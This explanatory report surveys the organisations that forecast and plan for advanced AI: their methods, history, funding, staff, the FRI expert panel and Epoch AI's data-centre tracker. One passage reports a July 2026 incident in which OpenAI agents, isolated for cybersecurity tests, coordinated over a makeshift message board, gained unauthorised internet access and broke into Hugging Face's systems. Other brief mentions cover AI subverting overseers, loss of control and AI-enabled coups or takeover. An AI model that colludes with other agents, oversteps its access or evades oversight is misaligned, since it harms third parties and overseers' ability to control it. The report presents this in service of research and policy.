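# Organisations that forecast and plan for advanced AI: who they are, who pays them and what they can sell

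## What is this work, and where did it come from?

A few dozen organisations, most of them small nonprofits, study how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and what governments, companies and the public should do about it. Some track computing power and test results. Others collect probabilities from experts, write year-by-year accounts of how events could go, or draft plans and run exercises for officials. Many do several of these things. Their common subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary.

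The work falls into three activities. The first is forecasting, which means measuring trends and putting probabilities on stated future events. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes it as estimating the odds of future events and later checking the estimates against reality. Stating a number shows whether "probably" means 60% or 90%, and lets others score the forecast. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower scores are better, so over many questions, confident forecasters do well only if they are usually right.

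Scenario modelling means tracing how the future could unfold in enough detail to show which step leads to which. The author may offer the result as a prediction or as a recommendation. Either way it is hard to score. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the steps before them, all come true only about 35% of the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the US research organisation RAND, report both sides of the resulting argument. Proponents like the detail because it forces critics to name the step they doubt, and sceptics reply that a string of plausible steps can make an implausible whole. (Language models drafted most of that review's prose; its authors directed the work and checked the citations.)

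Preparation covers policy options, emergency plans and tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems and work through a scenario. It is modelled on defence planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners work out how to respond to a crisis without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability.

### One question, three kinds of answer

The difference is easiest to see on the question of when AI will automate AI research. The timing matters a great deal because AI systems that build better successors could speed up all later progress.

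Forecasters look for something they can measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. According to Sarma and colleagues, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 and had reached nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

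The forecast depends mostly on which of those two rates holds. Starting from five-hour tasks, a doubling every seven months gives tasks of about 100 hours by the middle of 2028, or two to three weeks of one person's work. A doubling every three months gives about 5,000 hours, which is more than two years' work. Chan and colleagues fall in between, tentatively estimating that AI systems will by then handle research projects that take people several months. The recent data fit the faster rate better. But extrapolation cannot predict a plateau or breakthrough, and succeeding at half of a set of test tasks falls short of running a research department.

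Forecasters can also ask people for their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, people with top-ranked records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. When the question assumed AI systems that outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, apparently from the superforecasters' 8%. The 18% figure is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome if a given policy or event comes first. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they lacked such conditions. An official given only the 20% figure can't tell whether any action would change it.

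A scenario writer asks what each answer would lead to. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers described a sequence in which AI tools first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built five scenarios from two variables: whether automated research drives rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two possible endings. CFG aims to show which policy problems follow from which assumptions, and does not predict any one outcome.

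The modelling consists of causal links, and the most important is the effect of AI progress on further AI progress. Better AI acts like a larger research workforce, but each advance is harder to find than the last. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. However, two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, so the data are consistent with both the gradual and the fast scenarios.

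Planners ask what has to be ready in either case. Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to pace or constrain that automation, and plan for its consequences. Their options include reporting rules, procedures for pausing particular workloads in data centres, war games, and emergency plans for labour-market shocks, geopolitical instability or a loss of control over AI. Alan Chan is also the lead author of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which lists things to measure, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for planners to act on. For instance, once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far away.

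Plans are uncertain, as forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Organisations also combine forecasting and planning. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the small US nonprofit AI Futures Project, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to 2040 from a forecast date of 2030.

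### The legal and funding terms

Most of these groups live on gifts, so describing them requires some American legal and philanthropic terms. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the US tax code, is a charity that pays no income tax on its charitable work and whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may charge for services, but it has no owners who could take the surplus. The law also forbids it to back political candidates and limits its lobbying, which constrains groups that produce policy advice. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a charity, it can sell shares to investors and pay them a return. A project without charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money, usually in exchange for a percentage.

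The recipient of a general support grant may spend it on any of its work, including rent and salaries between projects, while a project grant pays for one agreed piece of work. In regranting, a funder gives individuals a budget to award to projects they choose, so small sums can reach people the funder has never met.

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which non-payers cannot easily be excluded. A published forecast is a public good because many ministries can use the same forecast, and anybody can read it free once it is online. Each reader therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay, which explains much of why philanthropists fund so much of this work. But forecasters have some choice over whether to exclude non-payers, since they can answer a client's question privately and charge for the answer.

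### From Oxford and the intelligence agencies to a bestselling scenario

Since the 1950s, people have guessed when human-level AI would arrive, and until the 2000s they mostly did so as individuals. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, used the growth of computer hardware to estimate when it would match the brain.

The Future of Humanity Institute employed a permanent staff to study such questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005, initially for three years, and it lasted nineteen. Its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked together on what its closing statement called "big-picture questions for human civilization". Forecasting was one of its subjects. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed AI experts, who put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by mid-century at roughly 50%. The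 Centre for the Governance of AI, which now works on AI policy, began at the institute and, according to The Decoder, became independent.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed because of a decision by its host, not its donors. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. This is the institute's own account. Sandberg (2024), one of its senior researchers, warns in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, and he concedes that more effort on university politics might have helped. Still, even a generous donor cannot lift a host's freeze on fundraising, and many later groups set up outside universities.

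Methods for making and scoring forecasts came largely from American intelligence. On 30 June 2010 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, published a call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010). According to the call, analysts often had to forecast major events from little quantitative data, and individuals or small groups generally made those forecasts by expert judgement. The agency wanted better ways to gather probabilities from many people, weight them by factors such as past accuracy, and combine them. George Mason University (2011) announced a publicly funded contract of $2.2 million for the team it led.

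The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams gave probabilities on hundreds of geopolitical questions that would resolve within months or a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock called its best performers superforecasters, and a company, Good Judgment Inc, now sells their forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises what distinguished accurate forecasters. It ranks past performance in the same broad domain first, and places time spent deliberating, teamwork and intelligence above domain expertise.

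That ranking is hard to apply to AI because nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, and people who forecast well on questions that resolve within a year may not do so on questions that take decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a later tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

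AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, instead surveyed large numbers of AI researchers. The question that gets most attention is when machines will outperform people at every task, or "high-level machine intelligence". The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the survey published in 2018, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents in 2023 who were asked about the "full automation of labor" gave a median of 2116, although the two descriptions sound similar. Some people have also long suspected that experts always place AGI 15 to 25 years away, and 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. The surveys are good evidence that researchers' opinions changed, but much weaker evidence of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

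Some people appear more than once in this history. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), a long AI Impacts study of the intelligence tournament. He later worked at OpenAI and was then the first-named author of the scenario AI 2027.

Specialised groups appeared around 2022. Epoch AI began to compile data on the computing power and performance of AI models. Tetlock and others started the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and superforecasters. The testing group that became METR also began that year. The FTX Future Fund, a large donor interested in forecasting, opened and collapsed in the same year. ChatGPT came out that November and had 100 million users two months later, and the public suddenly took an interest in questions that had occupied a few specialists.

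*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out on 3 April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story of AI companies automating their own research. Popular YouTube videos retold the story, and a field used to circulating its work on blogs and forums gained a mass readership.

Later events kept attention on the subject. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in the spring. Anthropic is reporting on itself here, and Chan and colleagues call such voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, which is one reason to want outside measurement. The Hugging Face incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to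 work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Annual publications could not keep up with this pace. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates that year. Some of the people making the case for more forecasting and planning would also supply it. Chan's co-authors include staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group Forethought and the AI Policy Institute. But they also include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies would have to comply with the reporting rules.

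## Which organisations do it?

Most of these organisations have one main product and can be roughly sorted by it, though some do more than one kind of work. Epoch AI mainly publishes data but also makes forecasts, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, has run forecasting studies. Government bodies and AI companies do similar work in-house and also buy some of it from the nonprofits.

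### Measurement

Epoch AI collects figures on the whole AI industry. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine-learning models. They set up an organisation in April 2022, after their paper on trends in computing power succeeded. Its *Impact Report 2022* gives 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time, and its *2025 impact report* (2026) gives 21 full-time staff.

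Some of Epoch AI's data cover the inputs to AI, such as chips, money and data centres. It tracks the data centres through satellite images and permits. The rest of the data are mainly models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

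Epoch AI does not lobby or recommend policies, but its *Funders* explains that it may estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover. Its restraint seems to attract readers who distrust one another. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that it is "highly trusted by all camps", at least among people who work on federal policy in Washington. But Epoch chose which testimonials to publish, so they are weak evidence of its general reputation.

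METR runs its own tests on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded the group in 2022 as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it took its present name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

At first METR mostly measured what AI agents can do, and its time horizons come from that work. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI would probably do one day, but it has removed that item because AI systems can now do it.

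METR needs the cooperation of the companies it assesses. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also gave it access to models and a large amount of free use. METR accepts no money from these companies and no donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In late 2026 it listed 27 technical and six operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. According to AI Engineer, METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is likely to grow.

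### Expert and crowd forecasts

Three organisations collect opinions about the future of AI, and they differ mainly in whom they ask. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) picks its forecasters, usually subject experts and superforecasters. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, who co-led the team that won the intelligence tournament. FRI set out to show how to use forecasting in real decisions. It said in its launch announcement that early research had tested forecasting under clean experimental conditions but had not shown this.

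For one of its studies, with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), researchers asked biology experts and forecasters how growing abilities in language models would change the risk of an epidemic. The experts did not expect models to reach certain ability thresholds until after 2030, but models had already passed them, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Asking such panels for conditional estimates is a way round errors in timing. The experts' estimates of how much the risk would rise once models reached a threshold may still be sound, because they do not depend on the date.

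FRI's current size is hard to establish. Cause IQ's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, lists three employees and $1.4 million in spending for 2023.

Metaculus runs a website where anyone can forecast. The site publishes questions, combines the answers and keeps each person's record. Unlike most organisations in the field, Metaculus is a company, and in 2022 it became a public benefit corporation. By then it had gathered over a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions. Its charter now commits it to developing the community of forecasters, informing people who serve the public good, and giving the public more access to forecasts.

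Fewer people forecast actively than such totals suggest. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, 1,130 people took part, but only 54 answered more than three quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). This need not make the combined forecast bad. Metaculus has also begun to forecast topics that government statisticians cover. In *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss forecasts of a possible fall in total US employment by 2035, which differ sharply from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections.

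AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. Its surveys reach far more experts than a panel can, but the experts spend less time on each answer.

### Scenarios

AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has many readers but listed only seven people in late 2026. Five do research or lead it, and the other two handle operations, press, hiring and similar work. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now its executive director, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that the organisation itself says held up well.

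The staff also make forecasts that others can score. Eli Lifland ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He and Brendan Halstead led work on the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI capabilities. Thomas Larsen, who earlier founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, led the writing of the scenario *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project describes as its recommendation to American policymakers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is more cautious and does not present its five scenarios as predictions.

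### Strategy research

Strategy researchers ask what should be done about advanced AI and who is in a position to do it. The largest group of them is the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe founded it under its present name at Oxford in 2018, as the successor to groups started at Yale in 2016 and Oxford in 2017, and it became independent in 2021. Most of its staff work in Britain, but its parent body is an American 501(c)(3), according to GovAI's job advertisement *General Counsel*.

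GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff in permanent and visiting posts, up from about 30 a year earlier, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. In late 2026, its *Team* page listed 60 people, not counting outside affiliates. Sixteen of them were research scholars, who are normally appointed for one year, so part of the staff changes regularly.

Luca Righetti's work at GovAI on bioterrorism shows what this type of research adds to measurement. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a government cannot tell from a test score how worried to be. In a December 2025 report, Righetti built a simple model from historical cases, expert estimates and rates of comparable events. In this model, if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack,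 the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave similar middle estimates. All were very uncertain, and GovAI presents the figures mainly to demonstrate the method.

GovAI also trains people for the rest of the field. In 2025 it ran three-month fellowships for 81 people (74, according to the director's letter in the same annual report) and received 18,000 applications. GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Both programmes accepted about one applicant in 200.

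IAPS is closer to day-to-day policy in Washington. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists its three areas as threats to national security, access to computing power, and international competition and coordination. IAPS publishes specific proposals, which Epoch declines to do. One example is its work on closing gaps in American export controls on advanced chips. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations.

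Forethought works on questions that few officials deal with. Its subjects for 2026 included how someone might use AI to seize power in a coup, whether people could make deals with AI systems to lower the risk of a takeover, and who should govern space. Some of this work has an immediate use, since Forethought has advised companies on model specs, the documents in which they set out how their AI should behave. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) projected a staff of 12.93 full-time equivalents for 2026 on its basic budget and 16.02 on a larger one. Both plans depended on donations.

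Rethink Priorities, a think tank based in California, contributes to this field mainly by hosting other groups. Its *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced the launch of IAPS, and it is still IAPS's fiscal sponsor. IAPS relies on Rethink Priorities for operations and answers to its board. Rethink Priorities also sponsored Epoch when Epoch was new, and Epoch became an independent charity in early 2025. According to QURI (2026), Rethink Priorities has also sponsored QURI, a small maker of forecasting software, since 2023. Although the host's board has the final say, sponsorship lets a new group start work without first building a payroll department.

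Convergence Analysis, another nonprofit, has published research on AI scenarios and governance.

### Public bodies and RAND

The British government announced the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute tests advanced models and pays for research into their risks. It is a producer, a customer and a funder. It works with METR, which also thanks it for funding. It has consulted Epoch, and it recruits people who trained at GovAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, helped to found and lead GovAI, worked at OpenAI, and now also advises the prime minister on AI, according to GovAI.

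The European Commission's AI Office has bought help from the same small set of suppliers. METR has a contract to support the Office's methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and Epoch AI provided technical consultations in 2026. Governments gain expertise quickly this way, but if a ministry hires one of these groups to check another's findings, the two may already work together.

RAND is an American nonprofit that does a great deal of work for governments. It is older than the other organisations and works on a much broader range of subjects, of which AI is one. It publishes research, such as the review by Sarma and colleagues, and runs the forecasting platform on which Lifland is ranked. In October 2025 it joined Metaculus in a policy contest with $10,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *News*. Several of GovAI's affiliates work at RAND or advise it.

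The International AI Safety Report is a publication with a changing group of authors. It reviews existing evidence for governments and relies heavily on the other organisations' work. Two GovAI researchers, Sam Manning and Ben Garfinkel, helped write the 2025 edition. Stephen Clare, a GovAI affiliate, is the lead writer of the next one.

### Teams inside AI companies

AI companies have a large advantage as forecasters because they can see their own models before release. Google DeepMind employs Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, as senior director of frontier strategy and governance, and at least three other GovAI affiliates work there. OpenAI employed Kokotajlo to plan for scenarios. He later left and called for the leading companies to be more open.

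Outsiders see little of what these teams conclude, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Epoch AI an unusually concrete account of his company's work. The two organisations had written a paper together on how to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Shah said that Google DeepMind now uses the method to understand the abilities of its unreleased models, and that the results inform a variety of decisions. His colleagues were also extending the method to forecast dangerous abilities, but he was not yet sure they would use it.

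Companies buy forecasts as well. Google DeepMind commissioned a report in which Epoch AI projected computing power, electricity and training data to 2030. Epoch found that the likely bottlenecks could probably be overcome.

### The organisations compared

A blank cell in the table below means that there is no first-hand figure. It does not indicate whether the organisation has closed. The table omits company teams because they are parts of much larger businesses.

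| Organisation | Founded | Country | Legal form | Main output | Latest staff count | Active in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2022 | US | 501(c)(3) | Data and benchmarks | 21 full-time (2025) | Yes |
| METR | 2022 | US | Nonprofit | Tests of AI agents | More than 33 (late 2026) | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | US | 501(c)(3) | Expert and superforecaster panels | 3 employees (2023 tax filing) | |
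| Metaculus | | US | Public benefit corporation | Crowd forecasts | | Latest sign: May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | | US | | Surveys of AI researchers | | |
| AI Futures Project | | US | 501(c)(3) | Scenarios | 7 (late 2026) | Yes |
| Centre for Future Generations | | Belgium | Think tank | Scenarios and policy research | | |
| GovAI | 2018 | UK and US | 501(c)(3) with a UK subsidiary | Policy research and training | 60 listed (late 2026) | Yes |
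| Forethought | | | Nonprofit | Research on superintelligence | 12.93 to 16.02 FTE (projection for 2026) | Had funding to mid-December 2026 |
| IAPS | | US | Project of Rethink Priorities | US policy research | | Yes |
| Rethink Priorities | | US | 501(c)(3) | Research and hosting of other groups | | Latest sign: June 2026 |
| Convergence Analysis | | | | Strategy research | | |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | UK | Government body | Tests and research | | Yes |
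| RAND | | US | Nonprofit | Policy research | | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report | 2025 (first edition) | International | Publication | Reviews of evidence | | Yes, next edition in preparation |

The staff figures are not strictly comparable. Epoch counts full-time employees, GovAI's 60 names include visitors, and Forethought's numbers are a budget assumption.

### From a measurement to an exercise

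These types of organisation depend on one another. For example, Google DeepMind commissioned a joint paper with Epoch AI, and Epoch then used the paper's method to launch its Capabilities Index independently in October 2025. The index put many models on a single scale, which helped Epoch spot that AI progress may have accelerated around April 2024.

AI Futures Project was the next to use the index. Lifland told Epoch AI that his group had used it to estimate the recent rate of software progress, a parameter in its new timelines model. Software progress here means using better methods to get the same ability from less computing power.

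A parameter like this can change the forecast by years. Suppose, for illustration, that software must become 1,000 times more efficient before AI can do a researcher's job. That would take a little over six years if efficiency triples every year, but only three if it rises tenfold every year.

A scenario writer needs such a date to begin, and the plan in *AI 2040* responds to its forecast of 2030. The earlier *AI 2027* also drew on Epoch's work, citing it in a supporting forecast of how fast AI would improve itself.

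The last step is the tabletop exercise. AI Futures Project runs these too, and its managing director, Lauren Mangla, works on them. When officials take part in an exercise, their options depend on the timeline. With six years to go, they can pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, but with three they may have to rely on powers they already hold. This would help explain why lead time mattered so much in the war games that Sarma and colleagues describe.

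An error in the first step can therefore persist to the last, and an official can hear it from several sources. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told Epoch AI that his team often took values from Epoch's reports for its own timelines analysis, which informs its grants. Markus Anderljung of GovAI said that Epoch was among the organisations he cited most. An official who hears similar dates from a scenario writer, a funder and a think tank could easily take them for three independent opinions.

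The two main measurement groups, METR and Epoch, are not fully separate either. METR paid Epoch in 2025 to build a software-engineering benchmark. Ajeya Cotra was on Epoch's board as of January 2026 and on METR's technical staff later that year. Agreement between the two groups is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though these ties don't make their data wrong.

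### Where the field is thin

Of the 12 organisations in the table with a known country, nine are American and one is British. GovAI works in both countries, and CFG is in Brussels. The table lists none from China or anywhere else in Asia, but it is a selection of groups that publish in English, so organisations there may also do this work. Epoch AI, which tracks the largest data centres by satellite, has a similar gap in its data, and said in January 2026 that it would need larger donations to extend the tracking to China and other countries.

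Preparation is the least covered type of output. No organisation in the table has emergency plans or tabletop exercises as its main output, though several recommend policies and IAPS studies how governments could respond in time to AI-powered threats. At AI Futures Project, the managing director handles tabletop exercises along with press and hiring. Scenarios are the next least covered, with two organisations, and the better known one has seven staff.

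## How is the work produced, by whom and at what cost?

A forecasting panel, a database and a scenario need different kinds of labour. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) pays hundreds of people for about an hour of their time, Epoch AI's analysts count cooling fans in satellite photographs for its database, and AI Futures Project spent most of a year on a single scenario. All of this work depends heavily on judgement, including the database, although it looks the most factual.

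### LEAP: a panel of experts

In June 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people repeatedly. If a survey draws a new sample each time, its results may change only because different people replied. Sarma and colleagues think a fixed panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts respond best to new evidence.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how FRI recruited its experts. FRI wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it drew up lists of computer scientists who study AI, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. It found many of the computer scientists through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and the industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies. It also invited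 people TIME magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

Of the about 4,000 people on the lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for industry staff. Further recruits, presumably from the recommendations and the TIME lists, had brought the panel to 339 experts when FRI published the first results in November 2025. The panel included 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists.

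A low response rate is a problem if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. About 28% of the experts who replied had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they will most improve the world, and FRI counted ties to it broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who replied. FRI corrects for such gaps by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives some answers more weight than others until the panel resembles the original lists in age, education, employer and several other respects.

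The weights barely changed the results, which is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. For example, if the company employees who expect the fastest progress are also too busy to answer surveys, giving extra weight to their colleagues' answers won't recover their views.

The panel also overlaps with the field this report describes. Of the 119 policy experts, 75 work at 17 organisations that include Epoch AI, RAND, GovAI and IAPS, though also Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Some panellists therefore work for groups that publish their own forecasts or analysis.

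Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 through the company Good Judgment Inc, and 60 joined. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of the US intelligence tournament. Most of the panel's 1,400 members of the public had worked hard on earlier FRI studies, and FRI weights their answers to match the American population.

Each survey has five or six questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expected to run about 12 surveys a year but has been slower. It published the fifth on 23 February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. FRI published the results of the eighth in June, a year after the launch, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

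In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. FRI pays experts about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. That is roughly $227 an hour for an expert and $56 for a superforecaster. The actual hourly rates are somewhat lower, because the timer stops when people leave the page to look something up.

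### How LEAP combines and scores the answers

In one question, FRI asks what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. Each person gives three numbers. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the middle number, and has a one-in-four chance of falling below the lowest and the same chance of exceeding the highest. FRI takes the median of the experts' middle numbers, which was 18%.

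The median hides a good deal. A quarter of the experts gave a middle number of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. To show the full spread, FRI fits a curve to each person's three numbers and blends the curves into one distribution. It then splits the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

Total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their average forecasts

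For work hours in 2030, 53% of the variance came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 47% from disagreement among them. The split was close to even across all the questions that allowed this calculation. The experts disagree, but most also know that they could be wrong. One weakness of the method is that the shape of the fitted curves at the extremes is a guess, because nobody gave numbers for them.

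Murphy and colleagues score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and ranges with a rule that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. Suppose an expert's lowest number for work hours is 9%. If the true figure is 5%, the number is four percentage points too high and the penalty is 3. If the true figure is 13%, the number is equally far too low, but the penalty is only 1. Under this rule, experts do best on average by giving the number they believe has a one-in-four chance of being too high. FRI awards prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations, which human and AI judges assess.

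Forecasts can't be scored this way until the outcome is known, and many LEAP questions are about 2030 or 2040. FRI includes questions with earlier dates to see whether people who do well on those also hold distinctive views of the long run. Where no good data will exist, it plans to ask the panel to estimate the true value when the date arrives. This may be the only practical option, but the panel would then help to score its own forecasts.

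Wording has also caused problems. FRI dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Another question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the paper wrongly reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecaster could answer 23% while being certain that most panellists would not choose "rapid". FRI corrected the paper's wording after readers objected.

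Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel. Panellists' fees could use up most of it. If everyone answered eight surveys a year, the fees would come to about $580,000 annually, or $1.16 million over the grant period. The real figure is lower because people drop out; 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. Still, the grant is unlikely to have covered the fees, the prizes and the salaries of the panel's staff. Murphy and colleagues also thank a second funder, Craig Falls.

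Smaller panels cost less, but their results depend more on who is recruited. METR and FRI's joint pilot study on a sharp acceleration in AI progress, described earlier, had eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025), so one or two different recruits could have noticeably changed either group's median.

### Epoch AI's data-centre tracker

AI companies say little about how much computing power they have, so Epoch AI estimates it. Its database covers large AI data centres and is meant for researchers, investors and officials, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Anyone may download and reuse the data for free if they credit the source.

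Epoch AI's analysts first have to find the data centres. They learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Sometimes they have only a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

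From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, so Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free, low-resolution images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. A data centre's cooling equipment therefore gives a fair idea of how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit and on features such as the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

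Computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit document for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

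Permits are the other main source. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators. These figures can understate a site's power, since some of the largest sites have much less backup than they would need to run at full power. Epoch AI compares sources where it can. It had six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

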